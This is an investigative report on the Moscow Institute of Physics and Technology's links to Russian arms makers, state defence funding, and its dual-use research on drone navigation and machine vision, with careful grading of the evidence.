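# The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology's links to the Russian defence industry and military research

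## How MIPT trains students for defence enterprises and the armed forces

The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT, known in Russia as Phystech) is a state university in Dolgoprudny, a northern suburb of Moscow. It teaches physics, mathematics, computing and engineering, and admirers call it the Russian MIT. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for their experiments on graphene, are graduates. The university had 9,681 students in 2024, according to its yearly self-assessment, *Otchet o samoobsledovanii 2024* (2025).

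MIPT students spend much of their later study at outside institutes and companies. These include banks, internet firms and institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences, as well as makers of air-defence missiles, military radars and space reconnaissance systems. Western governments have imposed sanctions on MIPT.

### Founding

MIPT has had links with defence since its founding. In February 1946 the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Stalin to argue for a new kind of institute that would help the Soviet Union maintain and develop its defence potential. He wanted to select gifted students through hard examinations and have leading scientists teach them in the country's best laboratories. The government ordered the school's creation on 10 March, but the plan stalled that summer. The usual explanation is that Kapitsa had lost favour by refusing to work on the atomic bomb, though no document confirms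 this. A second decree, on 25 November, set up the school as a department of Moscow State University instead.

Many of the department's projects were secret, which was part of its appeal to ambitious students. MIPT says it took part in the Soviet atomic and space programmes from its first years. The department closed in the summer of 1951 after quarrels within the university. A group of academicians and an Air Force general, Ivan Petrov, then won Stalin's approval to revive it, and a decree of 17 September 1951 made it an independent institute. The "ss" at the end of the decree's number, 3517-1635ss, marked it as top secret.

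### The base-department system

MIPT still teaches students inside working laboratories, as Kapitsa planned, through what it calls the Phystech system. Students work and study for part of their degree at an outside institute or company, called a base organisation, or base. The MIPT teaching department there is called the base department, and specialists from the organisation make up much of its staff.

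MIPT assigns each student to a base that matches their interests. Students spend the early years mostly on compulsory mathematics and physics. They normally start regular work at the base in the third year, though MIPT also mentions the second, and from then on they are in effect part-time employees. They must also pass the base's own courses and examinations. During the two-year master's degree, which follows a four-year bachelor's, they spend four or five days a week at the base and one at MIPT. They base their thesis on that work and must successfully defend it before a committee of MIPT teachers and base staff to graduate.

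This arrangement lets an employer assess students over a long period before hiring them, and the students also do research on its problems. To keep people, Russian Space Systems, the company behind the GLONASS navigation satellites, offers MIPT students placements, extra stipends and paid research, then a guaranteed job in Moscow with three years of social support. MIPT's *Основная образовательная программа высшего образования* ("basic educational programme of higher education", 2024) for the master's degree in space technologies sets out these terms. MIPT issues a document with this title for each degree, signed by the rector. MIPT gets working engineers as teachers and the use of the bases' equipment and technical literature.

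Students do not have to stay at the organisation where they train. The Academy's Institute of Control Sciences, for example, employs just over 100 of the more than 500 graduates of its base department. A placement at a weapons maker is therefore good evidence of what a student learned and worked on, but weaker evidence of a career there.

MIPT had 103 bases in 2005. Its *Основная образовательная программа высшего образования* (2025) for one master's degree, in radio engineering and computer technologies, covers 19 base departments at 22 organisations. Many of these organisations are plainly civilian, including the state bank Sberbank and its software company, the telecoms operator Rostelecom, a railway research institute and a firm that automates nuclear power stations. Bases elsewhere in the university include the internet company Yandex and many Academy institutes in biology, physics and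 mathematics.

Some civilian-owned and Academy bases also do defence work. The Institute of Control Sciences gets more than half its budget from applied work for defence companies, the industry ministry, the space corporation Roscosmos, the police and the security services. The Institute for Theoretical and Applied Electrodynamics, another Academy institute on the same degree, is Russia's lead organisation on radar visibility, meaning how easily radar can detect an object. It also studies graphene and superconductors. The makers of the Russian Elbrus processors count defence among their main markets. All of these descriptions come from MIPT itself.

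It is harder to say how many students train for defence work. In 2024, MIPT had 897 students on degrees run in "network form", a legal arrangement in which a university and a partner organisation deliver a degree together. Of these, 760 were master's students, about a fifth of all MIPT students at that level. But the count includes students on degrees run with civilian partners, and it leaves out students at bases that have no such agreement. Only nine organisations, for example, are network partners in the radio-engineering degree.

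### The defence bases

Six bases stand out because defence is central to their work as MIPT's degree documents describe it.

| Base organisation | Main work | Head of the base department | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almaz-Antey | Weapons and radars for air and missile defence | Pavel Sozinov, general designer | Radar technologies, master's, 2025 |
| NPO Almaz | Surface-to-air missile systems, including the S-400 | Nikolai Nenartovich, general designer | Radio engineering and computer technologies, master's, 2025 |
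| Radiofizika | Phased-array radars; antennas for missile warning and missile defence | Boris Levitan, general director | Radio engineering and computer technologies, master's, 2025 |
| Vympel | Missile-attack warning, missile defence, tracking of objects in space | Igor Makushev, general director | Radio engineering and computer technologies, master's, 2025 |
| Kometa | Space-based command and reconnaissance systems | Viktor Misnik, general director | Space technologies, master's, 2024 |
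| TsNIIKhM | Research for defence and state security; dual-use and civilian products | Sergei Bobkov, general director | Space technologies, master's, 2024 |

In every row, the department head also holds a top post at the enterprise, so the same people oversee the teaching and have an interest in hiring the graduates. At NPO Almaz, Nenartovich himself graduated from the department, as did A. A. Lemansky, general designer of the S-300 and S-400 missile systems.

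The departments teach subjects related to their employers' products. Vympel's department teaches students to design algorithms that process data, control a system and make decisions, and to write software that runs them in real time on powerful computers. Vympel needs such software for the command posts of Russia's missile-warning network. NPO Almaz has a second base department, within the bachelor's degree in aviation technologies. MIPT's *Основная образовательная программа высшего образования* (2021) for that degree lists its main subjects as radar, electronic countermeasures, digital signal processing and software for anti-aircraft missile systems.

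Other aviation and space bases do a wider mix of military and civilian work. The aviation degree relies heavily on TsAGI, the central institute for aerodynamics, where students learn about flight dynamics, structural strength and noise. One TsAGI department applies neural networks to aircraft aerodynamics, which has no particular tie to weapons. MIPT says it teaches the space degree at the defence industry's largest state enterprises and at Academy institutes. However, one of the degree's bases is Energia, which is responsible for Russia's crewed spacecraft, and graduates of that department have written software for the International Space Station.

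The head of the department of geocosmic physics is Andrei Grigoriev, general director of the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that funds high-risk research for defence. The department's students learn to receive and process satellite images, using a practice station that receives them from weather satellites, including American and European ones. Extracting information from overhead images takes the same skill in meteorology as in intelligence work.

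*Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) examines the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, an international physics centre where MIPT has a department. Hryn'ova, a researcher at the French national research centre CNRS, argues that the Joint Institute helps to train staff for the missile and drone plants in the same town, and that MIPT belongs to a consortium that trains specialists for the arms industry. In 2009 over 30 per cent of graduates from a different university, Dubna State University, joined military-industrial enterprises in the area. This makes Dubna a plausible route into arms work for MIPT's students too, but it does not show how many have taken it.

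### The radar master's programme

The master's degree in radar technologies is the clearest case of training for a single arms maker. MIPT's *Основная образовательная программа высшего образования* (2025) for that year's entrants names Almaz-Antey as the degree's only base and lists only one base department. It also repeats a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that Almaz-Antey sold $9.42 billion of arms in 2019, making it the world's fifteenth-largest military company.

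The degree takes two years and includes at least 1,380 contact hours with teachers. MIPT wants graduates who can lead a team or serve as chief designer of a product, so students learn project management and systems design along with radar. They can add programming and further fundamental science through an individual plan. They also mentor student teams working on real problems. Students do research practice alongside their courses and can use the base's equipment and literature. The degree ends with a state examination and a thesis.

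For their theses, students join current research and development that Almaz-Antey and MIPT staff carry out for the company. MIPT lists the areas as special-purpose software, mathematical modelling and pattern recognition. Pattern recognition involves sorting signals or images into classes. In air defence, this can mean telling from a radar echo whether an object is an aircraft, a missile or a flock of birds. The department was growing before the full-scale war, with the number of theses in the aviation bachelor's degree rising from four in 2019 to 14 in 2021, according to MIPT.

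Pattern recognition is also the strongest evidence of AI in the programme. The programme lists the use of "methods of artificial intelligence" among the skills every graduate should have, but the criteria for judging that skill cover modelling, computation and technical documentation and do not mention AI. The thesis areas are broad and do not link any student's work to a particular missile or radar.

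Vitaly Kozar, who directs the scientific content of the degree, works mainly at a research centre of the Defence Ministry's air force institute. His publications include a method for keeping a homing system on target under jamming, an assessment of medium-range air-to-air missiles in combat, and work on interference between radar seekers, the devices that guide missiles to their targets.

MIPT names no future employers for these students. It gives their field only as industrial research and development, and adds that they may work elsewhere if qualified. Almaz-Antey is still the obvious destination, because the degree has one base, the thesis topics serve that base and a Defence Ministry researcher is in charge. In 2024, MIPT admitted only 22 of its 1,729 new master's students to the whole field of technical physics, which includes the radar degree.

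### The drone bachelor's programme

In 2024 MIPT opened bachelor's degrees in unmanned aircraft systems and in radar technologies. The fullest account of the drone course is *“Aerokitties” Fly in Swarms*, an investigation by T-invariant, an exiled Russian outlet that covers science. The state paid for 28 places across three specialisations: aviation, radar and drones. Another 18 students were admitted through quotas and targeted recruitment, and eight paid fees of 500,000 roubles a year. A student told T-invariant that the drone group had only 13 members.

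That is a small class by Russian standards. T-invariant estimates that the Moscow Aviation Institute had about 57 state-funded places on its drone bachelor's courses in the same year. Dubna State University launched a two-year programme in 2023 to train 30 engineers a year for a single drone factory, according to Hryn'ova. MIPT's intake is unusual for its quality. There were 27 applicants for each place, and successful applicants averaged more than 95 out of 100 in their entrance examinations.

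The students spend most of their time on physics, mathematics and programming. The specialised courses cover airframes, materials, engines, communications and navigation. They also cover machine vision, which lets a computer interpret what a camera sees, and programming for swarms, in which many drones coordinate their movements. Both subjects have civilian and military uses. For example, a drone that can find its way without an operator is useful to a rescue team and to an army when the enemy is jamming its radio links.

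Asked about careers, an MIPT spokesperson mentioned the irrigation of fields, search and rescue, and research in dangerous places. The programme's four industrial partners point towards other work as well, and T-invariant ties all of them to the war in Ukraine:

- Kronstadt makes the Orion, a drone for reconnaissance and strikes. The company's own website has advertised the Orion's record in the war zone.
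- The Ural Civil Aviation Plant has long had contracts with the Defence Ministry, and Russian forces use its Forpost drone at the front.
- Almaz-Antey sends employees to the combat zone to maintain air-defence systems.
- Geoscan, best known for drone light shows, does not acknowledge a part in the war. The prime minister of Bashkortostan, a Russian region, said that one of its subsidiaries supplied equipment to the front.

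The evidence is strongest for Kronstadt, which made the claim about itself. Hryn'ova also describes the company's plant in Dubna, which mass-produces the Orion and other large drones. The evidence is weakest for Geoscan, where it rests on an official's remark about a subsidiary. None of the evidence shows that MIPT students have worked on a weapon for these companies. Students who started in 2024 reached their third year, when regular work at a base usually begins, only in autumn 2026, and they will not finish the four-year degree until 2028.

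One student in the course's first cohort told T-invariant that some wanted defence jobs, some wanted civilian ones and some did not mind. The student leaned towards civilian work but did not rule out defence. By then the class had already been invited to visit Kotlin-Novator, a partner company that makes avionics for civilian and military aircraft and drones that go to the front. The course is also part of a wider effort on drones at the university, which set up an office to plan drone research in 2024, according to its annual report, *Годовой отчет МФТИ 2024*. The university also hosts a student bureau that builds drones.

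### The military training centre

MIPT's military training centre prepares students for service in the armed forces alongside their degree. The centre's origin, specialities, selection process, course length and the number of students who complete its courses are unconfirmed, as is any recruitment of its students into drone units.

Centres at other Russian universities illustrate the general model. USATU, the aviation university in Ufa, has offered three programmes. One trains career officers, who serve on contract after they graduate. Another trains reserve officers, who receive their rank and pass into the reserve, although they can choose to serve as lieutenants. The third trains reserve soldiers and counts as the equivalent of military service. At SUSU, a university in Chelyabinsk, students learn a military speciality free of charge in departments such as communications, tank forces and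 aerospace forces, and leave as reserve lieutenants, sergeants or privates. If MIPT's centre works the same way, its officer graduates would include both people who join the forces immediately and engineers who take civilian jobs but hold a reserve rank.

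## State funding for defence and dual-use research at MIPT

State programmes and companies also pay MIPT to do research in its own laboratories, and the sums have grown quickly. MIPT (2021) put its research and development in 2020 at 2.4 billion roubles. For 2024, it reported more than 2.5 billion roubles for fundamental research alone. Its annual report puts applied research that year at more than 5 billion roubles in the rector's foreword and more than 6 billion in the chapter on applied science. The share of this research that serves defence is unconfirmed.

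Some funders have a defence mandate, while others are civilian but pay for research that an army can also use, such as work on drones and machine vision. The main civilian channels are the National Technology Initiative (NTI), a state programme for new technologies, and Priority 2030, the government's main grant programme for university development.

| Channel | Who pays | Who sets the task | Who owns the results | Military customer |
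|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Research Foundation | The Foundation, from a subsidy | The Foundation | The state | Defence is the purpose of every project |
| Radar project with NPO Almaz | Apparently NPO Almaz | Apparently NPO Almaz | Unconfirmed | A missile maker |
| Drone research grants | The state, through the NTI | The state and the NTI | Unconfirmed | None named |
| NTI projects on AI | The NTI, with Sberbank on one project | Unconfirmed | A company that MIPT founded sells the results of one project | None named |
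| Priority 2030 | The government | MIPT, through its development strategy | Unconfirmed | None named |

### The Advanced Research Foundation

The Advanced Research Foundation (FPI) is Russia's counterpart to DARPA, the US agency that funds high-risk defence research. Dmitry Medvedev, then president, proposed such a body in 2010 because Russia had no effective equivalent, according to a lawyers' briefing on JD Supra (2013). Parliament passed the founding law in autumn 2012 and Vladimir Putin signed it on 16 October, as RIA Novosti reported in *Putin Signs 'DARPA' Future Research Fund Bill* (2012).

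Under the law, the Foundation supports defence and state security research that may well fail but could produce something fundamentally new. According to Siberian Federal University's summary of the law (2012), the Foundation studies possible threats, chooses lines of research, and looks for ideas that could lead to military or dual-use products. It then has to develop each idea until theory or experiment shows that it could work in practice.

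The Foundation's own slides, with figures up to 2023, describe how it chooses and runs projects. Applicants defend their proposal before its scientific and technical council, its management board or its board of trustees, depending on the kind of support they want. A contract follows two to six months after the application. Funding ceilings range from 3 million roubles for projects of up to a year to 2 billion roubles for projects of two or three years. Early work takes a technology from a concept to a first experimental proof, and later work takes it to a prototype.

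Contests are another route to state funding. India Education Diary's *Intelligent Image Georeferencing Technology Gets Support from the Foundation for Advanced Research* describes a contest for software that works out where a photograph was taken. The five finalists included a military space academy but not MIPT. A team from LETI, a university in St Petersburg, won the prize for the best technical solution with a neural network. The Foundation then offered a contract to continue the work for one of its customers, whom the article does not name.

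The Foundation can also set up a laboratory at a host organisation, recruiting specialists by competition and preferring young ones. To attract them, it sets pay at the highest of the averages for the host, the job category, the industry and the region. Staff can earn a 30 per cent bonus for good work and another 10 per cent for producing intellectual property. The Foundation pays monthly, caps overheads at 10 per cent and allows no profit. It decides separately on special equipment and subcontractors. A host therefore gains well-paid staff and modern equipment, but has little freedom over how to spend the money.

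The state keeps the rights to the results, according to UAS Vision, a drone news site. The Foundation passes results free to state bodies that need them for defence or security, and can sell or license them for other uses. By its own count, its projects created 878 pieces of intellectual property between 2013 and 2023. It transferred 253 of these to federal bodies and state corporations and licensed 514 to other organisations, which may include arms companies. The Foundation also moves whole research teams into defence enterprises or new firms.

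### The Foundation's work with MIPT

The Foundation's general director, Andrei Grigoriev, heads a department at MIPT, but this does not show that the Foundation and MIPT have run projects together. Better evidence is the project the Foundation launched in 2016 on superconducting qubits, the basic units of one type of quantum computer. It created a special laboratory for the work under the physicist Valery Ryazanov, according to *Grover's quantum algorithm was first demonstrated in Russia on superconducting qubits*, an article by Bauman Moscow State Technical University.

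*Superconducting qubits in Russia* (Besedin, Fedorov and colleagues, 2018) reported the project's results after two years. The researchers had built several types of qubit and carried out basic operations on single qubits. Two of the paper's four authors, Fedorov and Dmitriev, gave MIPT as an affiliation.

MIPT does not appear to have led the project. Ryazanov's slides on the work list VNIIA, an institute of the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, as the lead organisation, and Ryazanov's laboratory is at an institute of the Academy of Sciences. The paper also acknowledges support from Russia's nuclear agency and science ministry, so it does not show how much of the Foundation's money reached MIPT. The project was about computing hardware, not AI.

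The Foundation funds AI. In January 2019 it told TASS that it was developing software to find objects in satellite images automatically. The software was meant to distinguish aircraft from vehicles, cars from lorries and, in some cases, one make of lorry from another. The TASS article, *Russian research agency to design AI-based technology for decoding satellite images*, did not name any university.

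MIPT did very similar work soon afterwards. In 2020 its laboratory of special-purpose digital systems completed a preliminary project on detecting and recognising objects in satellite and aerial data. The laboratory then began a three-year project on the subject worth more than 300 million roubles, according to MIPT, which did not name the customer. In the same report, MIPT said that a department developing neural networks for image processing expected to sign a contract for over 296 million roubles in 2021. This may be the same project, since the subject and the sum are similar.

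The customer for MIPT's project is unconfirmed, as is any joint AI project between MIPT and the Foundation. MIPT's project matches the Foundation's in subject, the dates fit, and the Foundation uses the same Russian term, *avanproekt*, for its preliminary projects. But the term is common, and MIPT also uses it for the early design of a satellite network for connected devices, on which it worked with a satellite manufacturer. Several state bodies could also have wanted software to interpret satellite images.

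The laboratory does both civilian and security work. It developed a reconnaissance system that won an award at Army, the defence ministry's arms exhibition. It also began working with the environment ministry to count animals in nature reserves, using more than 2 million photographs and 66,000 videos from camera traps. Both projects require software that finds objects of interest in a large number of images.

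### Contracts with defence companies and state bodies

A radar project with the missile maker NPO Almaz is the clearest case of defence research on MIPT's own premises. In 2020 an MIPT laboratory refined a mathematical model that simulates a multifunction radar, which can search for targets and track them at the same time. The project was worth 39 million roubles, about an eighth of the 300 million that MIPT's school of radio engineering and computer technologies reported for research that year. MIPT lists the project just before a group of orders from state institutions, which suggests that NPO Almaz paid for it.

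Civilian bodies also order work with possible military uses. The science ministry paid for an Arctic monitoring system that combined telescopes, seismic sensors and drones that survey sea ice. The telescopes detect and track objects in near-Earth orbit. Vympel, one of MIPT's defence bases, does similar tracking.

In its report for 2024, MIPT says it successfully tested drones for monitoring the sea with the Northern Fleet, in the Far East and on the Black Sea. It does not say who paid for the tests with the fleet. The NTI's fund and Rosatom backed a related project, in which drones surveyed ice from the decks of nuclear icebreakers. MIPT also plans a larger project to monitor and protect stretches of water, partly with uncrewed boats.

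### The drone research grants

Russia began a national project on unmanned aircraft in January 2024. It is officially civilian, though T-invariant reports that it also funds military enterprises. T-invariant found documents for a research competition covering 2024 to 2026, with a budget of nearly 5 billion roubles. MIPT won the most grants, five of the thirty, followed by the Moscow Aviation Institute with four.

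MIPT's five grants, for engines, computer vision and navigation, are a sixth of the total number, but its share of the money may be much smaller. An average grant would be about 165 million roubles, and the largest, 311 million over three years, went to Innopolis University in Tatarstan. MIPT received the smallest, 7 million roubles for satellite navigation, which is close to the size of an ordinary science grant. Its 142 projects with the Russian Science Foundation, the main state funder of basic research, averaged about 5.4 million roubles in 2024.

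ITMO, a university in St Petersburg, received 168 million roubles from the NTI's foundation for a system that lets drones interpret their surroundings and make their own decisions. ITMO says the system will suit tasks from detecting crop disease to monitoring moving objects, and will work on existing Russian drones. A customer could therefore adapt it to military work without commissioning a new system.

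The NTI oversees the competition, and MIPT has some influence over what the NTI funds. MIPT's drone office helps set the research agenda and drafts technical assignments. Once the state adopts the assignments, they go to the NTI's fund, which chooses who will do the work. MIPT can therefore help define research for which its own laboratories might compete. It is unconfirmed whether MIPT drafted the assignments for any of its five grants.

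Experts from AeroNext, an industry association that T-invariant describes as close to the authorities, doubted that the money would produce Russian technology. They said two years was far too short to develop an engine that could compete with foreign ones and put it into production, and they expected companies to relabel imported parts as Russian to meet domestic-content quotas. The criticism applies directly to MIPT's engine work, though AeroNext was criticising the programme as a whole and did not accuse MIPT of relabelling anything.

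In 2023 Russia's Audit Chamber found that the NTI had missed deadlines on more than half of its state-funded projects, according to T-invariant. A grant is therefore weak evidence that a project will produce a working drone component.

### The NTI centre for AI

The NTI funds university competence centres, each devoted to one technology, and MIPT hosts the one for AI. T-invariant links MIPT's NTI work on AI and batteries to its grants for drone navigation and engines. However, the projects MIPT reported for 2020 were civilian.

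One was a control system for small power stations in the Arctic. The centre helped write software in which pieces of equipment trade energy on a virtual market, so that the station can organise itself without a central controller. MIPT says this makes the station 15 to 20 per cent more efficient. The centre also publishes a quarterly review of the AI industry. In 2020 the review covered subjects such as decision support and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. MIPT's special-purpose laboratory also uses reinforcement learning.

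The NTI and Sberbank also funded iPavlov, a project to develop conversational software. The project produced DeepPavlov, a library of AI tools that other developers can build on. About 70 per cent of the library's installations were outside Russia. Sberbank used a related product in two of its customer channels. MIPT founded a company to sell the technology, which had orders and contracts worth 18 million roubles by December 2020.

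None of this work had a named military customer. But the Foundation told TASS in 2019 that image recognition, autonomous navigation and speech processing would be among the AI technologies most in demand for defence. MIPT has received civilian funding for work in all three. Because DeepPavlov was widely available, a defence company could have used it without a contract with MIPT.

MIPT's robotics work also has civilian backers. The government's Analytical Centre and Sberbank support a humanoid robot project, for which MIPT has built a test site and a digital platform where developers can design and train the robots.

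### Priority 2030 and the turn to military uses

The largest known award for drones and AI at MIPT comes from Priority 2030, which the university joined in 2021. T-invariant's *Scientific Front* reports that MIPT was to receive 830 million roubles in 2026 for projects that combine the two, more than any other university. This single-year sum is about five times the average grant in the drone competition.

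MIPT's rector, Dmitry Livanov, has repeatedly said that Priority 2030 money should bring about change rather than support routine work or established projects. If MIPT follows that rule, the award will mostly pay for new research. T-invariant names no military customer for that research.

The government nevertheless wants the armed forces to benefit from such work. On 31 January 2025 Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister, held a meeting at Era, a military research park in Anapa, on how AI could help units in the war zone and make weapons more effective. According to T-invariant, he said that most current and planned developments "have dual-use potential" and that the task was to apply them to military problems.

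The remark sets out a policy but does not show that the army has used any particular MIPT project. Andrei Belousov, who supervised the NTI and led the national drone programme before becoming defence minister, is well placed to carry out the policy. Five days after Manturov's meeting, Russia launched an accelerator programme to support dual-use technologies. Its participants included start-ups and university research groups.

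## MIPT's research on drones, navigation and machine vision

Much of MIPT's publicly known dual-use research concerns drones and other unmanned vehicles. Since 2024 the institute has announced a navigation system that works without satellites, a module that catalogues objects in a drone's video, a simulator for testing drone designs and a program that interprets radar data for driverless vehicles. All four have civilian uses, but they also address problems that armies face, because military drones have to find their position and recognise objects too.

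### How drones navigate without satellites

Most drones find their position using satellite signals, such as those from the American GPS or the Russian GLONASS. These signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them with false ones (spoofing). T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) gives the example of a spoofed drone that turns for home but flies towards enemy territory. Jamming can also cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, leaving the drone without instructions even if it can still find its position.

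The usual backup is inertial navigation. Gyroscopes measure how the drone turns, accelerometers measure how its speed changes, and a computer adds up the measurements to estimate how far the drone has moved from its last known position. The method needs no outside signal, so it cannot be jammed, but small errors build up.

If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, then after a time *t* the error in speed is *bt* and the error in position is ½*bt*². An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, puts the position estimate 18 metres off after one minute and 1,800 metres off after ten. Real instruments have several errors, which change during a flight, but the example shows why inertial navigation works better for short gaps in satellite coverage than for long ones. According to T-invariant, jamming zones in Ukraine are usually small enough for a drone to cross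 using a basic inertial system.

For longer gaps, a drone needs an outside reference. In visual navigation, a computer compares the camera's view with a stored map or images with known coordinates, and corrects the estimate when it finds a match. In the example above, correcting both position and speed every minute would keep the drift below about 18 metres, plus any error in the match. Drones can also navigate by the stars or by variations in the Earth's magnetic field, but cloud hides the stars and detailed magnetic maps do not exist for every region.

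Visual navigation is older than modern AI. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles compared stored images of the terrain with the ground below, according to a joint investigation of Russian autonomous weapons by the Ukrainian investigative group Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian technology outlet AIN (2026). Neural networks make this comparison more reliable when snow, darkness or an unusual camera angle changes how a place looks.

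A surveyor whose drone loses its signal in the mountains and a soldier whose drone is jammed can use the same software. Object recognition software that finds and follows a vehicle in video can likewise help a rescue team or an artillery unit. The main differences are the training images and how people use the results.

The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero may already have made this transfer. It sells monitoring drones to civilian agencies and makes the Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target). In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Bondar (2026) infers that both products use the same AI software, though the main evidence is the similar name. The civilian drones use AI called IRRA to spot faults in energy infrastructure and the edges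 of fires and floods, and a Lancet operator told an interviewer about an AI aid called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach.

### Four grades of evidence

The function of a navigation or recognition system does not reveal whether MIPT built it for the armed forces. That depends on who paid for it, who ordered it and who uses it. The evidence about MIPT falls into four grades, from weakest to strongest:

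- an institutional tie, such as a shared programme or membership of the same consortium
- a funded project on dual-use technology
- a patent or contract with a stated military purpose
- the use of MIPT's work in a fielded weapon, meaning one that troops have in service.

### Institutional ties

MIPT has many ties to the defence industry through its base departments and drone degree, and another through its AI research. It hosts an NTI centre for AI that works with a consortium of more than 30 members. Slides from MIPT list the arms maker Almaz-Antey among them, along with Sberbank, the state railway company and the oil producer Gazprom Neft. Membership gives Almaz-Antey a route to the centre's research, but it does not show that the centre has done any work for the company.

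T-invariant calls MIPT and ITMO pioneers of drone swarms and says they have centres that specialise in them. Its evidence is stronger for ITMO, which has a state grant to program swarms and a researcher who lectured on them at a pro-war drone festival. MIPT's drone degree teaches swarm programming, but none of the university's five drone grants is for swarms. T-invariant also quotes MIPT staff telling applicants that all the basic departments are invested in drone development. That suggests wide interest in drones, but it doesn't show that MIPT is developing a swarm for the army.

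MIPT's student design bureau has a weaker connection to defence. Students founded it in 2018, and T-invariant translates its name as "Aerokitties". They enter engineering contests, print drone parts, design circuit boards that process flight data, carry out test launches and run careers workshops for schoolchildren. None of these activities involves a weapon. The bureau's head, Nikolai Tsaturyan, has met the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, together with MIPT's rector. One of the bureau's drones shares its name, Albatros, with a Russian drone manufacturer that discussed AI guidance with the Defence Ministry, but the shared name is not evidence that the two are linked.

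Alexander Makhnev co-founded the design company Stratim, which makes weapons, after finishing a master's degree at MIPT in 2017. T-invariant reports that Stratim has been supplying combat drones to the front. The company showed its first Russian-made models, including the Shchegol, Krasava and Rusak, at an exhibition in August 2023.

Stratim shows that an MIPT education can lead to work on military drones, as might be expected given the university's defence bases. This does not make the company's drones a product of MIPT. There is no confirmation that Stratim has used MIPT money, laboratories or patents, and Makhnev finished the degree before the student bureau existed.

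### Dual-use projects

MIPT's announcements describe what each of its four systems does, but give less detail about funding and testing.

| System | Announced | Function | Funder | Reported tests | Stated uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual test range | 2024 | Simulates drones and their surroundings | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Faster drone development; "combat and non-combat situations" |
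| RadarSFEMOS | 2025 | Separates moving from stationary objects in radar data | Unconfirmed | Two public datasets, with accuracy of up to 89 per cent | Driverless lorries and robotaxis |
| Fasetka | May 2026 | Finds a drone's position without satellites | The NTI's fund | Helicopter and drone flights, with accuracy of up to 6 metres | Disaster areas, industrial accidents, pipelines, "special tasks" |
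| Neuroparser | August 2026 | Turns video into a record of objects and their locations | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Industrial inspection, monitoring of land, search and rescue |

Fasetka is the best-documented system. According to *Drones taught to see the road without GPS and GLONASS*, an article on the Russian technology news site www1.ru, it looks for features that change little over the year, such as roads, buildings, riverbeds and power-line poles, and compares them with a satellite map stored on board. It combines several kinds of image because each is useful in different conditions. For instance, thermal images still show a building's outline in winter, and radar can pick out the shape of a forest whether or not the trees have leaves.

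Older visual systems usually need a camera that points straight down, but Fasetka works with the camera tilted by up to 45 degrees. The developers achieved this by training a neural network on artificially generated views of the ground from different angles.

MIPT's developers tested the system on a helicopter and on drones. At an altitude of 1,000 metres its accuracy reached 6 metres, close to that of ordinary satellite navigation. This appears to be the best result, and the typical error, the number of flights and the weather are unconfirmed. These details matter because the system's main selling point is that it works in all seasons.

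Most of Fasetka's stated uses are civilian, but they include "special tasks" in radio silence, when a drone sends no signals that could give it away. Armies and security services need to hide their drones more often than civilian operators such as pipeline companies do, so the phrase suggests military or security customers, although it names none. The NTI's fund supported the work, which makes Fasetka a funded dual-use project. The money may have come from one of MIPT's five drone grants, but this is unconfirmed.

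MIPT presented Neuroparser in August 2026 as an onboard module that gives a drone a "neural memory". The software picks out objects in live video, follows them and recognises them again if they leave the picture and return. It creates a digital card for each object with its type, coordinates and time of sighting. An operator can then check how long an object was in view, whether it moved and the confidence level of its identification.

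The software can also compare objects with samples the user has chosen in advance and add any matches to a report. MIPT says this reduces the operator's workload in rescues and inspections. A rescue team could use a picture of a missing person's car as the sample, and a reconnaissance unit could use one of a tank. ZALA's IRRA does much the same task, since it also marks objects in live video, works out their coordinates and writes reports. Neuroparser would therefore be useful to an army, though the similarity doesn't show that any army has it.

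RadarSFEMOS is the most clearly civilian of the four. MIPT developed it with Chinese scientists for 4D radar, which measures an object's distance, direction and height, and how fast it is approaching or moving away. Such radars work in fog, rain and snow, when cameras struggle, but their data are sparse and noisy. According to www1.ru's *Sixth Sense*, the software cleans up the data, allows for the car's own movement and works out which objects are moving. It learns without hand-labelled data.

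The researchers tested it on View-of-Delft and TJ4DRadSet, two collections of radar data from road traffic. Stepan Andreev, who directs MIPT's telecommunications centre, said the method was ready for mass-produced radars that cost a fiftieth as much as lidars, the laser scanners that many driverless cars use. It is intended for lorries and robotaxis, which the article calls "drones". Military radars also have to separate moving targets from their background, so the method has some dual-use potential, but the tests on traffic data give little indication of how well it would work against aircraft.

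### Stated military purposes

The virtual test range is the only one of the four for which MIPT has mentioned combat. Engineers can use this supercomputer to fly a digital twin, a computer model of a particular drone, through simulated places that obey the laws of physics. According to www1.ru's *Will accelerate drone development*, the university's press service said the developers wanted to test drones in "combat and non-combat situations".

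The range comes from MIPT's advanced engineering school of radar, radio navigation and software engineering. Mark Ovsyannikov, a senior employee there, said that engineers could use it to rehearse emergencies as well as typical flights. Alexei Rudometkin, who heads the work, said its purpose was to help the whole drone industry develop, not to earn money from sales. Several companies in that industry supply the front, so some of the likely users are military.

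The press service's remark is stronger evidence than Fasetka's "special tasks" because it explicitly mentions combat and comes from MIPT, but it is weaker evidence than a contract. Simulated combat could mean practising an attack or checking whether a cargo drone can cope with jamming. No customer for the range has been confirmed.

Molfar and AIN name Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at MIPT, as a co-author of patents on recognising military equipment automatically, searching for objects by image and guiding aircraft. In 2022, before those patents, Gavrilov spoke about cameras for drones, real-time image processing and navigation without GPS.

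If the description is accurate, at least one of these patents has a military purpose in its subject, which none of the four announced systems has. But the patents' numbers, owners, filing dates and exact wording are unconfirmed, and each could change their meaning:

- If MIPT owns them, they are evidence about the university's own research. If a company or a ministry owns them, they may reflect a contract with MIPT or Gavrilov's work outside it.
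- The filing dates would show whether the research began before the full-scale invasion of February 2022.
- The wording would show whether military vehicles are what the invention is for or only one example of what it can recognise.

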